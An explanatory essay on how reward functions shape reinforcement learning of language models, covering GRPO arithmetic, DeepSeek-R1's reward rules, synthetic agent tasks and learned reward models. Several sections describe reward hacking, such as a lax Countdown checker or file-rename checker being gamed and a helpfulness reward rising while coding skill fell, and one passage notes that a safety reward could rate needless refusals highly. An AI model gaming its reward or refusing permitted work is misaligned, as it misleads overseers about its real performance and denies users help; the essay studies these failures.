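# Human-defined reward functions and the limits of self-improvement in language models trained by reinforcement learning

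## What does a reward function do when a language model learns to reason?

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The models that now solve competition mathematics and write working software have gone through at least two kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. The model develops its own way of reasoning, but people usually decide what earns a high score. How much of this a model could decide for itself directly affects how far it could improve without people.

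### From predicting text to earning a reward

For pretraining, developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program called an optimiser then adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Researchers call this stage self-supervised because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything.

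The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and remarks on the calendar of 2009. Next-token prediction favours text that resembles the training data, and a common mistake in algebra may resemble it as closely as a correct solution does.

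Reinforcement learning doesn't need text to imitate. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. It reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off, receiving a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many trials it settles on heating when the room is cold, because that brings more reward. The rule that maps each situation to an action is called the policy. The thermostat learns its policy through these trials without anyone writing it, but a person chose the 70°F target that determines the reward.

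In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka explains that the policy is the language model itself. The situation is a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the action is the whole answer, including the reasoning. The reward is usually one number for the complete answer. Training starts from the pretrained model rather than from random behaviour. This matters because a network that wrote gibberish would almost never produce a right answer. Lambert points out that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas developers who train a language model on human preferences build the reward themselves, which gives them flexibility but also creates a new source of problems.

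Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can test the answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the steps. The model produces several candidate answers to one prompt. A checker, or verifier, marks each answer, usually with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A training algorithm converts the marks into instructions about which answers to favour, and the optimiser changes the model's parameters accordingly. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

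### How GRPO turns scores into an update

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe using it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and proper formatting. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so over 10,400 steps the model made more than five million attempts, far too many for people to mark by hand. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

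GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which states how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the $G$ attempts in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The optimiser makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely, in proportion to these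 numbers.

| Correct attempts out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by $G$, as in Bay and Yearick. Software that divides by $G - 1$ gets a standard deviation of 0.5 for the same four rewards, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

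The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO removes it and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward instead. This is less precise because every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so when an attempt contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too.

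A group in which all four attempts score 0 gives the model nothing to learn from. Every reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage comes out as 0. A group with four correct answers gives the same result. Such unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, eight attempts will all fail about two times in three. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems. In the setting of *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved another 22.5%, which left one prompt in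 five to learn from.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance across training. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not establish that these problems cause the weak performance. It does follow from GRPO's arithmetic that, with a right-or-wrong reward, a model can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

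Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts have the same result. For example, one success in 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87. A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to remove this bias. Lambert notes that rare successes on the hardest problems then count for less, and that these may be the most valuable to learn from. Engineers make this choice too, but it only changes how strongly the model learns from a reward, not the reward itself.

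In this kind of training, only the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so if someone swapped the rewards, giving wrong answers 1 and right answers 0, the same arithmetic would train the model towards wrong answers just as steadily.

### The penalty for drift

A model that chases reward without restraint can lose abilities that it acquired in pretraining, such as writing readable sentences. Developers therefore usually add a second term to the objective. In Lambert's notation, slightly simplified, training maximises

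$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the expected reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are; it is zero when they agree exactly. Developers set the number $\beta$. A large value keeps the model close to its starting point and a small one gives it more room to pursue reward. Raschka compares the penalty to a rule that stops a chef from turning an Italian restaurant into a barbecue place overnight.

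Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Because the reference moves, the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it changes in total. According to the company's longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they updated the reference because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from where it began over thousands of steps. The preprint also notes that PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so longer answers accumulate more of it, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead.

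As *Beyond Variance* (2026) notes, the rewards in a unanimous group contribute no update, but the divergence penalty still applies, so the group may pull the model back towards the reference model without helping it solve problems.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

RLVR is practical because many problems are much harder to solve than to check, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) analyses one example, the numbers round of a British television game, in which players combine six numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a given target. Researchers have adopted the puzzle, often with only four numbers, as a test of reasoning in language models.

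*LLM-First Search* (2025) gives the example of reaching 50 from 39, 66, 33 and 13, using each number once. One solution is 39 + 13 = 52, then 66 ÷ 33 = 2, then 52 − 2 = 50. Anyone can check this in a few seconds, but finding it requires a search. A player has 24 options for the first move (six pairs of numbers times four operations), 12 for the second and 4 for the third. Multiplying these gives the 1,152 possible paths that *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts for a puzzle with four numbers.

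Going from four numbers to six makes the search much larger but lengthens the check only from three operations to five. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts 30,965,760 ways to order six numbers, bracket them and choose the operations, before removing duplicates and invalid calculations. The same method, which counts some equivalent paths separately, gives 7,680 for four numbers. The general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, although a proposed solution is quick to test.

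People can supply the reward for training a model without supplying the solutions. A programmer who is poor at Countdown can write a correct checker in a few lines and use it to score a model on puzzles the programmer could never solve.

The gap depends on the task and on the form of the answer. If the model had claimed that no combination reaches 50, the checker would have had to try all of them. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports that the company left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it is hard to determine whether they are correct, and kept problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. Guo and colleagues also found it hard to construct a dependable reward for writing tasks.

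### Reward hacking

A checker is useful only if it tests the right thing. Suppose a Countdown checker compares the value of the model's expression with the target but doesn't check which numbers the expression uses. For a target of 50, the answer "25 + 25" then earns full marks whichever numbers the puzzle supplies. Sooner or later, one attempt in a group will use a trick like this. If the attempts that follow the rules fail, the trick gets a large positive advantage, and because it works on every puzzle, training keeps reinforcing it. The average reward climbs towards 1 while the model gets no better at Countdown.

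This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better by the criterion that the reward was meant to express. The criterion is the standard for a good output, here a valid solution under the rules of the game. Reward hacking requires only a gap between criterion and reward and enough attempts to find it, so it can happen without any intention to cheat. Lambert describes the reward in training on human preferences as at best a proxy for the real objective, and Guo and colleagues warn that a reward is easier to exploit when a model assigns it than when fixed rules do. The drift penalty slows reward hacking but cannot rule it out, because it measures distance from the reference model rather than the quality of the answer.

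### Four things that someone or something must supply

The reward in RLVR looks like a single number, but several separate contributions stand behind it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it compactly. The training data consist of questions paired with answers, and the reward is 1 if a function finds the model's output equivalent to the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. Taking that definition apart yields three ingredients, and a fourth that has no symbol in it:

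- Tasks are the problems that the model attempts. They have to be hard enough to leave something to learn and easy enough for some attempts to succeed.
- Reference answers are the known correct answers against which a program compares the model's. Some tasks need none: in Countdown the target is part of the puzzle, and any valid route to it will do.
- A checker is the program or model that decides whether an output meets the criterion. It may match answers, run software tests or evaluate an expression.
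- The criterion is the judgement about what deserves reward in the first place. Whoever rewards a matching final answer has decided that a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation.

Guo and colleagues attribute their success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computing power, and contrast these with large-scale human annotation. Their list omits the reference answers and the criterion, which were just as necessary for the mathematics problems they used but are easy to overlook once in place.

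A system can take over one of the four while people keep the rest. For instance, a short program can generate unlimited Countdown puzzles, and so could a model, but an engineer would still have written the checker and chosen the rules of the game as the criterion. To be fully autonomous, the system would have to supply all four, including reference answers for tasks that need them. Claims that a model "improves itself" are often based on its supplying one or two, so the following sections identify who supplies each.

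## Which parts of the reward did people decide in DeepSeek-R1 and its successors?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful case for separating what people decided from what the model learned through its own attempts, because DeepSeek published the reward rules and much of how it prepared the training data. Before reinforcement learning, many developers train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero therefore received only scores for its own attempts, with no demonstrations of how to solve a problem.

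### Two rules and a template

The score was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with a reference answer. A match earned 1 and anything else earned 0. In programming, a checker ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward went to attempts that enclosed the reasoning between two markers, separating it from the answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had found such models prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

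DeepSeek put every question into the same short template, which described a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, with markers around each part. The template included no advice on planning, checking or trying another method, because the researchers wanted to observe what the model developed by itself. But people still decided that the model should think before answering, and the format reward enforced this.

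With equal weighting, GRPO can reinforce correct formatting as strongly as a correct answer. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are wrong, but one uses the markers properly and earns a format reward of 1. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, so that attempt has an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in a group would get if everything else were equal. The model can therefore learn the format even from problems far too hard for it to solve. Once every attempt follows the format, the format reward is the same across the group and no longer affects the advantage, which then depends only on accuracy.

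Trained with this reward, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. When the researchers took the most common answer among several attempts, it scored 86.7%, far above the average of human competitors. The model's solutions also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. No rule rewarded length or reconsideration. Attempts in which the model caught its own errors presumably ended in right answers more often, so training reinforced them.

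DeepSeek's choices still mattered here. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The model's use of the word "wait" surged at around the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, but its base model had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data included many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

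### The problems and their answers

*DeepSeek-R1* lists four sets of reasoning problems, all in Chinese or English:

| Subject | Problems | What the model submits | What decides the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program or a repaired program | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
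| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Automatic check of the answer |

It is unclear how much of this data R1-Zero used. The list combines the reinforcement learning data for both models, and the description of R1-Zero's reward covers mathematics, code and logic but not science. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek counts as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the table adds up to 80,000. Adding the 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 harmlessness prompts, which only R1 trained on, would not close the gap. The code set has a smaller discrepancy, since the text lists 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to the 17,000 competition problems, while the table gives 17,000 for the two combined.

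DeepSeek's mathematics set consists of exam and competition questions, from regional contests up to international Olympiads. The company took its mathematics prompts only from competitions held before 2023, to keep them separate from the tests it would use later. Examiners and competition organisers had presumably worked out most of the reference answers long before DeepSeek collected them, so it could train with little new labelling.

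DeepSeek also chose subject matter that was easy to check. It left out proofs, which limited R1-Zero's mathematics practice to problems with short answers. In science it used only multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. These are easy to mark, but a model that picks at random among four options would earn the full accuracy reward on about four of 16 attempts without understanding the question. Random guesses do not push training in a consistent direction, but they add noise that questions with numerical answers largely avoid.

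The logic set mixed puzzles from the web with program-generated ones, such as the 24 game, a game much like Countdown in which the target is always 24. As with Countdown, a program can both generate the puzzles and check the answers.

Code was the one area where a model helped build the checker. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites. The sites do not publish their original test cases, so the company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write small programs that generate test inputs. The company told the model to make the inputs varied and adversarial, including some large enough to make slow solutions time out. It also gave the model a worked example for a string problem, with generators for random text and for one character repeated many times.

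Some of these tests were bound to be faulty, so DeepSeek filtered them in two rounds. It first ran submissions known to be correct and threw out any test that they failed. It then ran submissions known to be wrong and kept tests that exposed their errors. The model generated the tests, but DeepSeek relied on the "correct" and "wrong" labels on existing submissions to decide which ones to keep. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this procedure for the examples used to start R1's training, so it may not account for every test used with R1-Zero.

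### A preference written into the formula

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single solution. An accuracy reward does nothing to discourage that. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

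The count covers the chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the answer. If the model writes 500 words of reasoning about an English question and 400 of them are English, the reward is 0.8. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward.

Suppose four attempts all reach the right answer in the right format, with language-consistency scores of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Under R1-Zero's rules, all four would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. With the language score added, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.166, and the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation. On problems the model has already mastered, the preference for a single language therefore determines the entire update apart from the drift penalty. The same would happen on problems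 where every attempt fails.

DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters that it had trained on R1-style solutions. The reward kept the model's language stable, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text.

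The experiment could measure how much performance the model lost for the sake of readability, but not whether the loss was worth accepting. Someone at DeepSeek made that judgement on behalf of users, and it counts toward the reward as directly as a correct answer does. The formula is also only a rough measure of readability, since it calculates the share of words in the target language. When that language is English, a muddled argument written entirely in English scores a perfect 1.

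R1 also differed from R1-Zero in other ways that reflect human taste. Before reinforcement learning, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote others using these as examples, and people checked the results. The model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on this material scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%. The later stages, which included learned reward models for general requests in the last 400 steps, raised it to 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%. Too much changed between the two models to attribute such differences to the language reward.

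Developers have since put more preferences of this kind into their rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, from quick replies to maximum effort. DeepSeek produced them partly by applying a different length penalty to each mode during reinforcement learning, which required deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer. When rules or test cases cannot determine whether an answer is good, DeepSeek now has the model in training judge attempts against rubrics, and also uses a small set of human annotations.

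People also chose the goals for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers aimed for correctness, "emotional intelligence" and task-specific quality in the general stage of reinforcement learning. They also used responses written by human experts as examples of style, because optimising on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

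### Hard questions, a reliable verifier and compute

Guo and colleagues credit R1's reasoning to hard questions, a reliable verifier and computing power. Computing power was the easiest of the three to price. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per processor per hour. This excludes the cost of pretraining the base model.

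*DeepSeek-R1* goes further and argues that such methods have the potential to solve any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex the task is for humans. Its results do not establish this, because even a perfect verifier would give only zeros on a problem that the model never solves. Someone also has to supply easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or a reward for partial progress.

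DeepSeek had not used large-scale reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering tasks, because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. As a result, R1 did little better on them than its predecessor. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version, since it thought a training environment for tool use was "not hard to build".

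### From exam questions to working environments

Developers have since turned much of their attention to agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in many steps. A list of answers is rarely enough to train an agent. It needs an environment to act in, such as a code repository with the necessary software installed or an imitation of a shop's ordering system, and a checker that can inspect what it has done there. Someone has to build each environment and make sure it is consistent with the task and the checker.

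The training of GLM-5 combined purchased human work with automated selection. For mathematics and science, the developers used public datasets and problems they prepared with outside annotation companies. These companies also helped write science and engineering questions that require tools. Competitive programming problems came mainly from Codeforces and existing datasets. For agents, the developers assembled more than 10,000 environments from real software engineering, along with command-line tasks and multi-step searches.

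The GLM-5 team selected mathematics and science problems of the right difficulty by keeping those that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. A stronger model's success is evidence that a problem has a solution and that its reference answer is right, and it costs far less than asking a mathematician. However, a developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to use for this check. The team also assigned judge models or other evaluation systems to each subject and data source to mark answers right or wrong, so even a right-or-wrong reward may come from a model's judgement.

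By late 2025, DeepSeek was using a model to write tasks for agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a test on 50 of these tasks, chosen at random. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that wrote them, solved only 12%, while the best closed model from another company solved 62%. A model can write tasks it cannot solve because it can start from the solution. The 62% score shows that most of the sample was solvable. The low scores don't prove that the tasks were good, because models also fail broken tasks.

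DeepSeek then tested whether training on the synthetic tasks helped with other work. It started with a version of the model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. This is better evidence that the tasks were sound than the difficulty scores are, since faulty tasks would be unlikely to produce gains on tests that other people wrote.

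Outsiders cannot easily examine the tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had created thousands of environments for V3.2 but had not released them or the system that generated them. Tongyi, a research group at Alibaba, had also not released its generating system or the environments, which it used for supervised fine-tuning. *Agent World Model* offers a public pipeline that generated 1,000 environments for everyday activities such as shopping, travel and finance. Each environment runs on code and a database, so a program can track what the agent changes.

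The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline for training research agents that synthesises research-level questions and generates examples of an agent working on them. After one round of training, the agent reasons and plans better and can produce the data for the next round. The developers still needed verifiable data for the reinforcement learning stage, because a better agent does not by itself provide a reliable reward.

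### Checking the checkers

When a model writes both a task and its checker, the two can agree with each other and still be wrong. *UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, states a minimum condition for such tasks:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the environment before the agent starts, $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a finished state that the task's author can reach, and $R$ is the checker. The checker must reject $\mathcal{E}_0$ and accept $\mathcal{E}^*$. A program can test both conditions, which catches many careless mistakes, such as a task that is already complete when it begins.

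The condition is still weak. For example, if the instruction is to rename a file from "draft" to "final", a checker that only looks for a file called "final" satisfies both equations, because no such file exists at the start and one does at the end. An agent could then earn the reward by creating an empty file called "final" and leaving "draft" where it was. A Countdown checker that doesn't check which numbers the player used has the same flaw. UI-Mate therefore added a separate stage that stress-tests each checker against the instruction and repairs it.

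DeepSeek gave models still more of this work for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a September 2026 model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. DeepSeek trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. A correct task has no critical flaws in the three parts or in how they fit together. DeepSeek observes that models are beginning to be able to construct their own training tasks, but calls the ability "far from perfect".

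Several specialised agents share the work of creating programming tasks. One decides whether a software project can run in isolation and whether a program could check changes to it. If so, this agent picks a starting point in the project's history, designs a difficult task and lists what the checker should test. Some tests must fail before the task is done and pass afterwards, which corresponds to the condition in *UI-Mate*. Others must pass before and after, so that an agent cannot break an old feature to add a new one.

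Another agent then installs the software, writes the test code and the task description, and removes any traces that would reveal the solution. Several agents attempt the task. An inspector checks their attempts and the environment for factual errors, mismatches between tests and instructions, and opportunities for reward hacking. If it finds a problem, a repair agent corrects the task and sends it back for another inspection. Whenever DeepSeek reuses a task in a new training run, the new attempts provide further evidence about its quality. Training required millions of isolated environments running at once, so people could not have reviewed every attempt.

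The pipeline starts from tasks that people needed done and software that they chose to build. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners used the model in their daily work and volunteered records of those sessions, including the model's failures. The pipeline imitates the tools that appear in those records and turns the failures into new exercises. For programming, it also draws on public GitHub projects with more than a set number of stars, which users award to projects they like.

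DeepSeek left the training algorithm unchanged at this stage, so it attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's gains from the stage to better data and environments. Its published curves show performance rising with more training on synthesised tasks, but they do not compare these tasks with hand-built ones. Its account of the pipeline also gives no figure for how many faulty tasks get through. If the inspecting agents miss a flaw, training could reward the wrong behaviour many times before anyone notices.

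The reward for building tasks can also be hacked. If it measured only difficulty, a broken task would score highest because nobody can solve it. DeepSeek added correctness to the reward to prevent this. Agents now do much of the checking for correctness, but they apply a definition of a good task that the company chose.

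## How do rule-based rewards differ from learned ones?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rewards calculated by fixed rules. Users of R1 would also ask for stories, edits and role-play, which have no correct answer for a program to check against, so DeepSeek used learned rewards for these requests. A learned reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on examples of better and worse responses so that it scores the better ones higher, but they don't specify how it should calculate the score.

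### Learning a score from comparisons

The learned-reward method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, this way.

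Each example for the reward model is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a note of which one the judge preferred. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores that the network gives to responses A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's actual choice:

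$$L = -\ln P(\text{preferred response wins})$$

Suppose the judge preferred A, but the network scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The difference is −0.6, so the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.354, and the loss is 1.04. The optimiser adjusts the network to raise A's score and lower B's, and the strength of this adjustment is 1 − 0.354 = 0.646. If the scores later in training are 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. The strength of the adjustment falls to 0.119 because the network already scores A well above B.

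Over thousands of pairs, the network lowers its loss by learning features that preferred responses tend to share. These may include accuracy and clarity, but also length or a confident tone, because the formula cannot distinguish the features the judge cared about from those that happened to accompany them.

A reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to both scores in a pair doesn't change the loss, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself, whereas a 1 from an answer matcher means that the answer matched. GRPO can still use the scores because it subtracts the group's average. However, it magnifies small differences, as with the language-consistency reward, and small differences in a reward model's scores may be noise. Four responses of nearly equal quality might score 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53. Their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and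 +1.34, about as large as if the responses really differed in quality.

### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

To train its helpfulness model, DeepSeek had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, choose between responses. Srivastava and Aggarwal call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback and note that it costs much less than human annotation. The prompts came from public datasets and users who had agreed to share their data.

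DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs using written instructions, which *DeepSeek-R1* prints in full. Their format comes from Arena-Hard, a test of chat models. The judge had to answer the prompt itself first, then compare both responses with its own answer and correct any mistakes. It also had to consider whether the responses were helpful, relevant and concise and, where the prompt called for it, creative. Finally, it chose one of five verdicts, ranging from response A being significantly better to response B being significantly better.

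Language models that compare two responses may favour one position over the other. To reduce this bias, DeepSeek had V3 judge every pair four times, randomly choosing which response to present as A each time, and averaged the results. If the choices were independent, V3 would still have seen about one pair in eight in the same order all four times. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

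Dropping close comparisons makes the labels more reliable, but the reward model is then not trained on them. During reinforcement learning, it has to rank several attempts by the same model at the same prompt, and many of these will be close in quality.

The reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an extra output for the score, and DeepSeek trained it on the 66,000 pairs for one epoch. DeepSeek describes the loss only as pairwise. The standard pairwise loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

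DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its predefined guidelines. The model learned from individual responses rather than pairs. Such training usually converts the model's score into a probability that the response is safe, with a score of zero corresponding to 50%.

The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only that dataset's model scored the response. A safe but needlessly unhelpful refusal to a safety prompt could therefore score as well as a careful answer.

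DeepSeek used preference rewards sparingly. The second stage of R1's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added these rewards and general prompts only in the last 400. It had found that using the rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

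Guo and colleagues report that during this stage R1's scores on two tests of user preference rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (Arena-Hard). An earlier stage that focused on reasoning had raised the AlpacaEval score only from 50.1 to 55.8 and had lowered the Arena-Hard score, so the learned rewards and the general prompts probably account for most of the later gain. But in both tests a version of GPT-4 picks the better response, and R1's reward data came from a judge that used Arena-Hard's prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to produce responses that this kind of judge rates highly.

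In January 2025, R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses without knowing which models wrote them. This suggests that people liked R1's answers, but the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the learned rewards.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured the pattern that DeepSeek saw, with reward going up and performance going down, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, since asking people about every response in a long training run would be impractical. They optimised language models against a second reward model, the proxy, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then declined, while the gap between the two scores grew.

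For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, to zero gives the peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 7.39, beyond which the model is worse than it was before training.

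Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so they could predict the gold score. Larger language models performed better overall but over-optimised by about the same amount. The penalty for drift raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given distance, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In their setup, stopping earlier would therefore have worked about as well as the penalty. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps is a way of stopping early.

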